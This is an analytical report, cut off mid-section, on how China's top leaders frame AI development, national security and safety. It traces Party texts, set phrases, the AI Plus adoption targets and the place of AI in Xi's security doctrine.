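# How China's top leadership frames AI safety, security and development

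## Who speaks for China's leadership and how its statements work

China declared artificial intelligence (AI) a national priority in 2017, and in July of that year the State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan with targets running to 2030. Xi Jinping, who has led the ruling Communist Party since 2012, gathered its top leaders to study AI in 2018 and 2025, and in July 2026 he spoke in Shanghai on how the world should govern it. Over these years he and his colleagues have described AI as a source of growth, a matter of national security, a threat to jobs and social order, and a technology that must stay under human control.

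A speaker can hold all four views at once, but they conflict when an official has to choose, for instance, between deploying a powerful system quickly and holding it back for tests. This report examines which views officials set aside in such cases, how much weight the leadership gives the gravest dangers, and whether its language has led to laws, institutions and agreements with the United States. It starts with Xi's case for development, then covers national security, technological self-reliance, jobs and order, and human control. It then turns to the premier and vice premiers, the changing weight of risk since 2017, the Party's 2024 order to build a supervision system for AI safety, what officials have built since, and what Xi has agreed with American presidents.

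Nearly all the evidence is public language, because the leaders argue in private.

### The people and the bodies

China has parallel Party and state hierarchies. The Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* describes the state as entirely under the Party's control. Xi heads both hierarchies, as the Party's general secretary and the country's president, but his power comes from the Party post. He also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces.

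Xi leads the Politburo, a group of some two dozen senior leaders, and its innermost circle, the Standing Committee. When the Standing Committee's members planted trees in Beijing in April 2025, Xinhua, the state news agency, listed them by rank: Xi, Li Qiang, Zhao Leji, Wang Huning, Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Li Xi. The Fujian Medical Products Administration, a provincial drug regulator, included the item in its staff study bulletin, *理论学习参考* (2025), which gives some idea of how far down the system a leader's remarks travel.

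The Central Committee is larger and meets less often, usually about once a year, in closed sessions that the Party calls plenums. A Party congress elects it every five years. HK01's *五中全會：增選中央軍委副主席張升民為中央政治局委員* (2026), a Hong Kong news site's copy of the communiqué from the October 2026 plenum, shows the usual procedure: the Politburo presided, Xi reported on its behalf and explained a draft decision, and the committee adopted it. Attendance was unusually low. Of the 376 full and alternate members whom the 2022 congress named, 279 came, and the news report *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* (2026) attributes many of the absences to purges. A committee that its leader has thinned this much probably checks him less than the phrase "collective decision" implies. The next congress is due in the second half of 2027.

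On the state side, Premier Li Qiang runs the State Council, which turns Party decisions into programmes and regulations. One of his vice premiers, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for science and technology. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) reports that Ding also directs the central science and technology commission, a Party body, and sits on the Standing Committee. His statements on AI therefore carry Party as well as government authority.

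### Which texts count for most

Howard Wang, in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, ranks texts that the leadership approves collectively above all other public ones because of how the Party makes them. Drafters of a congress report spend a year on it and take in several thousand suggested revisions, so the final wording commits the whole leadership. Xi reads the report aloud on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee. The political scientist Holly Snape, in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, considers the report arguably the most important Party document.

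| Text | Who stands behind it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Congress reports, Central Committee decisions, five-year plans | The Central Committee; for the final five-year plan, also the legislature | Settled priorities and tasks that officials must carry out |
| Xi's speeches to Party audiences and Politburo readouts | Xi, with the Politburo present | His emphasis, often ahead of a formal decision |
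| The government work report | The premier, before the legislature each March | The tasks and targets of the year |
| State Council meetings | The premier and ministers | How ministries are to proceed |
| Speeches to foreign audiences | The speaker, for the Chinese state | Diplomatic positions and offers |
| Commentary in Party media | Editors or the named author | How the Party explains what it has decided |

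Only the top and bottom of this order follow Wang closely. The middle is ranked by who approves each text, and Wang warns that such rankings are tendencies, not laws. Xi's speeches in particular rank close to the first row. Party rules now require officials to check regulations and policy documents against the leadership's authoritative positions, which include Xi's collected speeches.

A Central Committee decision also prompts other institutions to act, which a speech seldom does. The committee adopted its reform decision on July 18, 2024, and the next day the Party group that leads the legislature's standing committee met to study it, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). The decision's tasks, including the AI supervision system, are due by 2029.

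Commentaries vary in authority. In the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, an unsigned editorial ranks above a "commentator" article, and both carry views that the Central Committee has approved. Ordinary articles rank lower. Some bylines are pen names for writing teams, such as "Zhong Sheng", which the paper uses to give its line on international affairs, often in an alarmed tone. An article that a senior official publishes under his own name has influence but does not carry the Central Committee's approval. In April 2025, for example, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an essay on AI for the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*. The newsletter AI Safety in China covered the essay.

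### Readouts and set phrases

For many meetings, the only public record is a readout, an official summary usually written by Xinhua. Xinhua's writers condense the meeting into a page or two of reported speech ("Xi Jinping stressed that") and choose what to leave out.

For AI, the main example is the Politburo study session. Roughly every six weeks, the Politburo takes up one policy issue, an outside expert lectures, and Xi speaks, according to a translators' note from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, says in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, that Xi's remarks have two audiences, the industry concerned and the bureaucracy. The lecturer at the April 2025 session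 on AI was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xinhua named him but published none of what he told the Politburo, so a topic's absence from a readout is poor evidence that nobody raised it.

The absence of an expected phrase is better evidence, because the Party fixes its set phrases, called *tifa* (提法), in advance. Qian Gang, a journalist and scholar of Party language, wrote in China Media Project's *Watchwords: the life of the party* (2012) that they are used "deliberately, never profligately". According to Wang, leaders and their researchers argue over wording in documents that circulate only inside the system, and a drafting team collects comments until the relevant body, typically the Politburo, approves a text. In 1986 a group working on political reform spent two days debating which phrase should sum up its conclusions. In 2013 the leadership announced a change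 of economic policy by changing its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive".

Once a phrase is public, lower officials repeat it word for word to show their support, a practice called *biaotai* (表态). A new phrase from the top can mark a decision. If colleagues do not use it, they may be resisting it.

Wang's main example is the formula that the leadership now applies to AI. In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, declared that development must be the Party's top priority. In 2014 Xi began trying out phrases that gave security equal weight, such as "equal emphasis on development and security", but they hardly spread. The Central Committee still put development first in its 2015 plenum communiqué, as did the five-year plan that followed. The committee did not adopt *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), coordinating development and security,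 until 2020. The formula means that officials should pursue both together and sacrifice neither. By Wang's count, Chinese newspapers used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. Xi still called development the Party's first priority in his 2022 congress report, so raising the priority of security had not lowered that of development.

Wang infers from the six-year gap that other leaders had resisted the formula. Xi may simply have been in no hurry, and the silence alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. But the plan drafted in 2015 was an obvious chance to adopt the formula, and it kept the development-first wording. Wang concedes that an analyst in 2014 could not have seen any of this. The gap became visible only after the formula spread.

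The same method applies to smaller signals. When Xi spoke in April 2025 of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, AI Safety in China noted that the government had never before used that phrase about the technology. The absence of an expected phrase can also be a signal. Before the October 2026 plenum, observers speculated that the Party would call Xi the "People's Leader", which would have signalled a rise in his status, but *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) pointed out that the title was missing from the readout. A phrase also gains authority when it moves from a speech into a Central Committee decision, even if the wording stays the same.

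Counting words is a popular but much weaker method. Foreign analysts made much of the word "security" appearing 91 times in the 2022 congress report, up from 54 in 2017. The Party's *Study Times* had warned in 2012 against judging priorities by word counts. Wang agrees and says what matters is where a phrase stands in the major documents and whether other leaders adopt it.

### One word for safety and security

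The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators into English must choose between them. Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine based in Shanghai, says safety in AI is about human control, while security is about matters such as content and cybersecurity.

Translating 安全 as "safety" or "security" changes the meaning of a question Xi asked in Shanghai in July 2026. The Chinese text of the speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026), reads "当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？" The English version that state media published, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), reads "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" The word "security" makes the worry seem to be about hackers, leaks or a hostile state. With "safety", which the Chinese also allows, Xi would be asking how to keep an algorithm's own errors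 from hurting people.

Official translators are not consistent either. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) has Xi calling for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction"; a year later, official translators chose "secure and controllable". DigiChina translated the standing official requirement for AI systems, 安全、可靠、可控, as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, while CSET translated it as "safety, reliability, and controllability" in 2025. In CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the American translators wrote "safety" in most of the text, although the Chinese drafters had chosen "security" for the standard's English name.

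Sometimes a neighbouring word shows whether *anquan* means safety or security. *Guojia anquan* (国家安全) is always national security, which China's National Security Law of 2015, as quoted in Decoding China, a glossary of official terms, defines to include the absence of threats to "the state's power to govern". *Anquan shengchan* (安全生产) is workplace safety. The Central Committee's October 2026 communiqué uses both senses in one sentence, calling for coordination of development and security and for attention to safety at work. The rest of this report uses "safety" or "security" where the context makes the meaning clear and keeps *anquan* where it does not.

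### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Leaders and foreign commentators use two further terms loosely, so this report defines them. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society. People could cause such harm by misusing AI systems that obey them, for example to make a biological weapon, or it could follow from a loss of control. *Loss of control* (失控, *shikong*) is when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. It need not be catastrophic, since it would include a program escaping its operators for a day and damaging a few company networks.

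In Shanghai, Xi called for timely measures to prevent *shikong* (loss of control), but he did not specify who would lose control of what. Chinese speakers also use the word in everyday speech for a crowd or a price that gets out of control. Xi's speech contains no word for catastrophe.

### Speaking at home and abroad

At the 2025 study session, Xi spoke as general secretary to the people who run the country, and his remarks went out to officials as guidance. In Shanghai, he spoke as president to foreign governments and companies. "Ensure the safety of AI" amounts to an instruction at the study session, and a ministry that ignores it runs a risk. In Shanghai, the same phrase states a position that can win China goodwill and that other governments may later quote back, but it doesn't commit any Chinese regulator to anything in particular.

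Ding's appearances in 2026 show the difference in emphasis. In January he told a national science conference in Beijing to strengthen basic research and China's "self-reliant capacity"; Xinhua's account does not mention AI governance. In October he met the foreign business leaders who advise Tsinghua University's management school, including Tim Cook. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), he spoke about governing AI for the benefit of all humanity and invited support for a new world AI organisation, with common security as one of its aims. That account does not mention self-reliance. The occasions differed, so the contrast does not prove he was insincere, but someone who read only one account would get a lopsided idea of his priorities.

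Alex Colville concludes in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that political security comes first in what the Chinese state means by AI safety. In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge, issued in Chinese and English, on what the English text called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took it as a sign of agreement with foreign developers on preventing catastrophic risks. Colville compares the pledge with domestic standards from March 2025, to which ten of its 17 signatories had contributed. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. This is strong evidence about the rules on what chatbots may say, but weaker evidence about what the leadership means by AI safety in general. A standard for public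 chatbots would focus on content in any case, and Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones.

The two audiences also overlap. *Qiushi*'s website published the full Chinese text of the Shanghai speech the day Xi gave it, so Party officials could study it like his other speeches. What they must do about it depends on whether its wording reappears in texts addressed to them, especially a Central Committee decision or a five-year plan.

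## The case for development: AI as a new productive force

Xi's economic language about AI has moved from speeches into binding texts. On a tour of Heilongjiang, a province in China's industrial north-east, in September 2023, he urged officials to create "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) faster. Ten months later the Central Committee put the concept into its reform decision. In August 2025 the State Council set national targets for the spread of AI, partly to build such forces.

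### What the phrase means

The briefing *Xi calls for 'new-quality forces of production'* (2023) cites a think tank's finding that the phrase was first used officially during Xi's Heilongjiang tour. At that point it was little more than advice to a region of ageing factories to pool its research resources and build new industries. Xi set out the theory behind the phrase at a Politburo study session on January 31, 2024. In the official readout on gov.cn, he called high-quality development an "unyielding principle", which echoes Deng Xiaoping's 1990s maxim that development is the hard truth.

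The full speech appeared later as Xi's *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (2024). He defined the new forces as advanced productivity that is led by innovation and breaks with the old path of growth. They arise from technological breakthroughs, new ways of allocating resources and industrial upgrading. In the Chinese text of his remarks, their core mark is a large rise in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A carmaker raises it by getting more cars from the same plant and workforce, but not by building a second identical plant.

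"Productive forces" is a Marxist term. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a guide to the 2024 reform decision for the newsletter ChinaTalk, defines it as whatever people use to produce things, including their skills, tools, materials and management. "Relations of production" are the social arrangements around that work, such as who owns a firm and who employs whom. In Marxist theory, the forces develop first and the relations have to adapt. Xi told the Politburo that productive forces are "the final cause of all social and political changes". For a Party that takes the theory seriously, technology policy ranks far above ordinary industrial policy. The theory also gives Xi a reason to change institutions, and in the same speech he asked for reforms to markets, research management, talent policy and scientists' pay.

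He did not mention AI in that speech, but in June 2024 he named it at a national science conference as one of several fields, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. A month later the Central Committee listed it among eight strategic industries. AI probably became more prominent later because it can change tools, skills and management in nearly every industry at once, whereas better batteries mostly help the industries that use them. AI also turns data into an input, and *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, notes that the Chinese government promotes data as a new factor of production. By August 2025 the State Council expected AI to bring "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and to transform the relations of production as well. In Shanghai in 2026, Xi placed AI in a line with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

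### Why delay looks dangerous

These premises make a strong case for speed. If productive forces shape everything else, and AI is the present leap in them, a country that adopts AI late loses market share and the means to pay for pensions, hospitals and defence, and it has to buy its tools from whoever moved first. Xi told the Politburo in 2024 that China's dependence on others for core technologies had not fundamentally changed. In Shanghai he called AI a "rare, historic opportunity", which implies that the opportunity can pass.

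Xi's worry about China's ability to compete predates ChatGPT by years. A New York Times report, summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr, traces it to June 2014, when Xi addressed China's science and engineering academies. He had read a forecast that intelligent robots would transform the world economy and that China would be their largest market. He wanted China to be the leading maker too, and asked whether its technology and factories could compete. Pan Yunhe, a vice president of the engineering academy, then formed a team to design a long-term strategy, and parts of the 2017 national plan repeat one of his papers almost word for word. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Chinese commentators who had boasted of their country's lead asked why the breakthrough had come from elsewhere.

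Triolo, writing in DigiChina's collection after the 2025 study session, judged that the leadership probably sees falling behind on AI as an "existential threat". This is his inference, and Xi does not rank the danger of lagging above all others in any of these economic texts. But the targets officials set are evidence that they act as if he had.

### From a doctrine to numbers

In his March 2024 government work report, Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI Plus" initiative (人工智能+) to spread AI through the economy. The government made new quality productive forces the first of its ten tasks for that year, according to a study reader on the doctrine compiled by NUAA, a university in Nanjing. The State Council set out the detailed programme seventeen months later in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a set of "opinions", which in Chinese practice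 are instructions to ministries and provinces.

The first half of the opinions calls for using AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The second half lists eight kinds of support, including models, data, computing power, talent, law and safety. The State Council wants the penetration rate of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

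These percentages are less exact than they look because the opinions do not define the rate. According to the New York Times report, the government has also not explained how it will measure the 2030 goal. Smart devices include phones, computers, cars, wearables and household appliances, so ordinary replacement purchases could bring the country much of the way to the goal. Such figures depend heavily on definitions. For example, *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), in the Thai newspaper The Nation, repeated a pre-conference claim that adoption in major Chinese industries had already passed 80%.

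An official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, told Xinhua that the opinions were necessary because people disagreed about what AI was good for, suppliers and users failed to find each other, and projects stalled in the "last mile" before real use. The remedies include shared testing bases in manufacturing, medicine, transport, finance and energy, and pressure on government departments and state firms to open their operations to AI suppliers first.

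Ministries then wrote plans for their own sectors. In their energy plan, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration call for at least five specialised large models in use across the power grid, generation, coal, oil and gas by 2027, along with ten or more demonstration projects and a hundred technical standards. Eight bodies led by the industry ministry (MIIT) issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), in which they plan to pick 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy, according to CSET's translation.

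Local governments went further. Chongqing, a municipality of some 30 million people, adopted an action plan in December 2025 that sets the 70% target for 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and 80% for 2027. In July 2026 it added a plan to 2030 with a 90% target and a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for its core smart-economy industries. Xi had warned against this sort of race in March 2024, when he told delegates from Jiangsu province to avoid a headlong rush, bubbles and a single model for every place. Two months later he reminded a meeting of executives and experts that upgrading an old industry also creates new productive forces. But he had also asked for better evaluation of officials' work on high-quality development, and it is much easier to evaluate whether officials met a percentage target than whether they showed restraint.

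Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026) reports that the Politburo renewed the programme at its economic meeting of July 30, 2026, calling for officials to "deeply implement the AI Plus Initiative", foster new forms of the smart economy and improve the governance of AI. Two weeks earlier in Shanghai, Xi had said that China's core smart-economy industries were worth "at least RMB 1 trillion yuan". ECNS's *Push to make AI a resource for all hailed* (2026) reports an industry ministry figure of over 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) for core AI industries in 2025, after several years of growth above 20%.

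Either sum is small beside an economy of more than 130 trillion yuan a year. Even if all 1.2 trillion yuan were value added, the sector would make up less than 1% of national output. The doctrine therefore depends much more on what AI does for steel mills, clinics and farms than on the size of the AI industry.

### Application before general AI

This helps explain why Chinese leaders talk so little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several American companies name AGI as their goal, but the State Council did not mention it in the AI Plus opinions. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who also wrote for DigiChina, argues that China believes it can win its contest with the United States through adoption. She points out that after ChatGPT, the government worked on market reform and wider access to computing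 power and data rather than concentrating its main resources on a few chosen AGI companies.

The NDRC official justified this choice by saying that the certainty of applying AI can offset the uncertainty of fast-changing technology and a changing external environment. Nobody in Beijing can know which model design will prevail or what Washington will restrict next, but a grid operator that has reorganised its data and trained its staff can use whichever model turns out best. China also has unusual strengths in applying AI. Huo Fupeng, who directs an NDRC centre for innovation, told ECNS that dense supply chains and a vast home market let developers test, refine and deploy their products at scale. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, estimates that users worldwide deployed about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, more than 80% of them in China.

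China's government also has good reason to prefer competing over the use of AI, because it has less private capital behind it and limited access to the best foreign chips. The New York Times reports that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, while private investors in the United States put in $285 billion in 2025 alone.

The strategy could still fail. If one country's general AI quickly gave it a decisive military or scientific advantage, widespread use of diagnostic assistants in Chinese clinics would matter little. Triolo thinks Chinese leaders increasingly suspect Washington of pursuing such an advantage. They have hedged somewhat, since the AI Plus opinions also support new model architectures and very large computing clusters. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, reads policymakers as tacitly willing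 to accept AGI if it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Helen Toner of CSET is more cautious about what can be inferred from public language. The 2025 readout contained nothing on large language models or AGI, and she leaves open whether the leaders were uninterested or chose not to raise such topics in public.

Three economic pressures make applying AI quickly attractive, whatever happens with AGI. First, China's population is shrinking and ageing, so the state wants machines to replace retiring workers and AI versions of city specialists to reach rural patients. Second, demand is weak. At a press conference three days after the opinions came out, the NDRC described low consumer confidence, fiercer competition between firms and falling returns on investment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Third, productivity is growing slowly.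 Xi complained to the Politburo in 2024 that some officials go back to inefficient, low-return expansion when they meet difficulties.

AI helps with the first and third of these more than the second. More productive factories add to supply, and China already makes more than its households will buy. The State Council wants to create demand with new products such as AI phones, home robots and companionship apps. These may bring some spending forward, but they do little for families who save because they feel insecure, and who will save more if AI threatens their jobs.

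### Where risk stands in the economic texts

These documents usually discuss risk near the end. Chongqing's draft plan, released for comment, devotes the eighth of its nine chapters to risk.

| Text | Where AI risk or governance comes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Xi to the Politburo, January 2024 | Nowhere | Security of supply chains and food, but no risks from AI |
| State Council opinions, August 2025 | Item 14, last of the eight supports | Opaque models, hallucinations, bias; monitoring, warnings and emergency response |
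| NDRC official, August 2025 | Last of five next steps | Effects on industries and jobs; safety risks in general |
| Politburo economic meeting, July 2026 | Last of three clauses on AI | A better governance system; no risk named |
| Chongqing draft plan to 2030 | Chapter 8 of 9 | Laws, supervision by type of risk, shared governance |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Second of four proposals | Abuse, malicious use, human control |

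CSET's translation of item 14 uses "security" in the heading, but the hazards under it are accidental, so "safety" fits better. They include hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and opaque or "black-box" models, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The State Council did not name loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Elsewhere in the opinions, it gave a full paragraph to using AI for security purposes such as disaster warning, policing and protecting the state.

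The July 2026 Politburo meeting shows most clearly what the leaders consider an economic danger. In the Chinese readout, AI governance appears in a sentence about building a modern industrial system. The risks the leaders asked officials to defuse were in property, debt, small local banks and workplace accidents.

A topic's low position in a Chinese plan is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because these plans conventionally set out tasks first and the conditions for achieving them afterwards. The AI Plus opinions list talent twelfth and law and finance thirteenth, yet nobody concludes that Beijing is indifferent to talent or finance.

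### Safety as a condition of growth

The placing does show safety's role in the programme, and here critics have a good case. Safety is one of the supports for AI Plus, like data or computing power, so officials have a reason to want as much of it as adoption requires but no clear reason to want more. The targets reinforce this, because the State Council set percentages and dates for adoption but not for safety. It also asked for rules that tolerate trial and error in AI applications, and the NDRC official repeated the request. A hospital director choosing between an early rollout and six more months of tests can find support for both in the opinions, but only the rollout counts towards a target.

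The official reply is that safety and development help each other, because people adopt what they trust. No leader says this so directly in these texts. Xi came closest in Shanghai, where he said that better laws, policies and ethical principles would let the "fine steed of AI" gallop "with both speed and stability". The NDRC official argued more practically that by dealing with safety risks and the shock to jobs, the government gives companies a clear direction and settled expectations about policy. Firms can invest when they know the rules, and a bank is more likely to use a model whose answers it can check.

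This reply is persuasive for the hazards in item 14. A hospital that buys a hallucinating diagnostic system suffers for it and will stop using it, so makers gain by fixing the fault. The reply is much less persuasive for harms that are rare and very large and that fall on people other than the customer. A company may never lose a customer for deploying a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and testing for that danger takes time without speeding up sales. The wish for faster adoption therefore gives officials little reason to demand such tests.

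Xi's Shanghai speech counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that the leadership cares about safety only for the sake of growth. He put growth and safety under separate headings, and called for protection against malicious use and for lasting human control without justifying either on economic grounds. But he was speaking to foreign governments, and the AI Plus instructions that Chinese officials have to carry out mostly cover dangers that would deter customers.

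## AI as a matter of national security

The AI Plus programme deals mostly with hazards that would deter buyers. Xi's security doctrine, by contrast, grew out of concern that the Party could lose power. Officials added AI to the doctrine late, as one of a growing list of fields it covers.

### The doctrine and its centre

Xi launched the Comprehensive National Security Concept (总体国家安全观) on April 15, 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he heads. Official translators now translate it as a "holistic approach to national security". The official English text of the speech, Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), lists eleven fields that national security had to cover (politics, the homeland, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, ecology, resources and nuclear matters), but AI is not among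 them.

Xi Jinping gave some fields of national security priority over others, calling the people's security the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task" and economic security the foundation. The May 2025 white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* defines political security as the security of state power and the political system, above all the Party's leadership and hold on government. The government avoids any conflict between the people's security and the Party's by declaring that Party, people and country are an inseparable whole, so officials who accept this cannot describe a case in which the Party itself endangers people.

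*Framing China's National Security* (2014), by the Chinese international relations scholar Shen Dingli, concluded that Xi saw domestic factors as the most substantial challenge for decades to come, though many observers had expected the new commission to concentrate on foreign threats. In its edition of *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the Center for Strategic Translation, an American project that translates Party texts, traces this concern to the side effects of growth. Opening the economy had let in the internet and foreign ideas, and had drawn officials into graft. Shortly before Xi took power, the Center adds, China's security ministry learned that the CIA had used that corruption to recruit informants inside the Party. According to the Center, Xi wanted officials to treat economic and ideological threats as seriously as military ones.

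The white paper instructs officials to stop nonpolitical risks from growing into political ones, and almost any AI accident could become such a risk. If a medical chatbot gives harmful advice, for example, an ordinary regulator can deal with it as a product fault. But if public anger then turns on the officials who approved the chatbot, the same fault threatens political security, and the Party has a reason to step in. Officials would then be judging the accident by the unrest it might cause, which is a poor guide to how many people it might hurt.

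### How AI joined the list

Henan University's bilingual explainer *A Holistic View of National Security* records that a Party congress wrote this view into the Party's basic policy in 2017. The Party's National Security Commission discussed AI at its meeting on May 30, 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Xi chaired the meeting, and Premier Li Qiang attended as one of the commission's deputy heads. According to the English readout that China's State Council published, the members called for officials to maintain political security, "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence", and speed up work on a system for monitoring national security risks.

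The 2023 meeting shows that AI had become a standing item for the Party's top security body, next to data and directly after political security. The meeting's readout does not describe any risks from advances in AI. It calls for preparing for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", but that passage concerns national security as a whole, and nothing connects it to AI. Foreign coverage made the readout sound more specific than it was. The Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) reported that the Party had warned of the risks of advances in AI.

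By the time of the white paper, the eleven fields had grown to twenty, with AI listed nineteenth and data twentieth. The government wrote in the paper that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring "unpredictable risks and challenges" and could even reshape the international security landscape. The part on emerging fields includes a passage headed "AI safety and security". The translators used "safety and security" for the single word *anquan*. The passage describes rules, assessments, staff and infrastructure without mentioning any particular harm that they should prevent.

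China's list of twenty security fields fits awkwardly with its objection to stretching the concept of national security. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked countries to oppose such stretching in AI, and to oppose putting one's own security above that of others. Two days later, a Xinhua commentary on the speech quoted this and then complained about artificial technology barriers, so American export controls are the likely target. In its defence, the government says in the white paper that it pursues neither "over-securitization" nor absolute security, yet the same document describes China's own export controls, data security reviews and security screening of foreign investment. Those measures may well be narrower than the American ones, but the government offers no test for distinguishing a broad view of security from an overstretched one.

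### AI as an instrument of security

The leaders also want AI for the security services and the army. In December 2020, Xi asked the Politburo to improve the use of science and technology in safeguarding national security. Zichen Wang guessed in his newsletter Pekingnology (2020) that this meant information gathering and cybersecurity. The 2023 commission meeting called for real-time monitoring and adopted guidelines on early warning. In an April 2025 speech, according to Xinhua, Xi called for both superiority in AI and monitoring of its risks.

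Xi was most direct about the army. On July 30, 2026, the day the Politburo renewed the AI Plus programme at its economic meeting, its members also held a study session on military modernisation, with a lecture by Sun Zheng from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the forces' information network, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system" (智能化军事体系). In Chinese military writing, "intelligent" warfare is the stage that follows mechanised and networked warfare, and it uses AI to help forces find targets, make decisions and strike. Xi tied these measures to the goals that the armed forces are to meet by their centenary in 2027.

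He made combat capability the standard for the work, calling it the "ultimate objective and testing criterion". He also asked for rigorous evaluation under conditions close to real combat. An officer who follows these instructions will want a drone that reliably hits its intended target, which improves safety to that extent. The officer has less reason to want a drone that waits for a human decision if waiting loses the engagement.

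Xi did discuss the Party's control of its soldiers. According to the Chinese readout, he wanted to ensure that the gun always obeys the Party's command, and he asked for closer supervision of major projects as part of the fight against corruption. Neither readout mentions human control over weapons, although Xi had said in Shanghai thirteen days earlier that AI must always remain under human control. The Politburo may still have discussed it, but the guidance officers received was the demand for combat capability.

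The Chinese readout also includes a paragraph, missing from the English report, in which Xi called for an integrated national strategic system, with central ministries and local governments strongly supporting the building of the armed forces. He did not mention AI companies, but much of China's AI work happens in civilian firms and universities, so such an order makes it harder to separate the economic programme from the military one.

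### Development as foundation, security as condition

Xi expects officials to reconcile these aims with growth by coordinating development and security. In his 2014 speech, he reasoned that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development. He illustrated this with the old idea that a wealthy country can build a strong army, and a strong army can protect the country.

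The Central Committee adopted the formula in October 2020 and gave development and security their own chapter in its recommendations for the 2021–2025 five-year plan. Xi explained the formula to the Politburo that December and later published the speech's main points as *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (2023). In the fourth of ten points, he said development and security were "of equal importance". In the fifth, he gave political security "the highest priority". Read together, the two points rank most kinds of security equal to development and the Party's own security above it.

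Most of the fourth point is about harmony between development and security. Its only practical direction to officials is to take "greater account of security factors" in pursuing development. Yuan Peng, president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, gave the lecture that day. A few months earlier, he had written that the pandemic showed how the gains of growth could vanish overnight. He argued that Deng Xiaoping's maxim that development is the hard truth needed a qualifier, and that "development with security" was the real hard truth.

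Later texts made the formula more binding. In early 2022 the Party sent its committees a study manual on the security concept, with a full chapter on the formula. That October Xi gave national security its own chapter in his report to the Party congress, calling it the "bedrock of national rejuvenation", and the congress added the formula to the Party's constitution. By the 2025 white paper the government had adopted something close to Yuan's idea, declaring in the Chinese text that development is a hard truth and security is a hard truth too.

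The formula rests on the idea that development and security support each other. Growth pays for soldiers, police and laboratories, and gives people a reason to accept the Party's rule. Order and dependable supplies let firms invest. By the same reasoning, a strong AI industry gives the state better defences, while a scandal over a dangerous or subversive model could bring a crackdown that sets the whole industry back.

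Both claims are plausible, but they concern what a country needs over decades, so they are little help with the narrower decisions officials usually face. For example, knowing that China needs both growth and security isn't enough to decide whether a company should delay a new model by three months for further tests.

Each side in such a dispute can also restate its case in the other's terms. The company can cite a heading in the Chinese white paper, 不发展是最大的不安全, literally "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (the official English is the milder "stagnation leads to insecurity"). The regulator can cite a heading shortly afterwards, which says that development is impossible without security. The government calls development the "primary task" and national security the "top priority", without clearly ranking one above the other. It also speaks of a "dynamic balance" between them, which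 allows officials to change the emphasis while keeping the same wording. Xinhua's commentators also left the priority unresolved when they applied the formula to AI in July 2026. They wrote that running fast and running steadily support each other, and that the demand for safe and controllable AI does not shackle its development.

### A test: the chatbot rules of 2023

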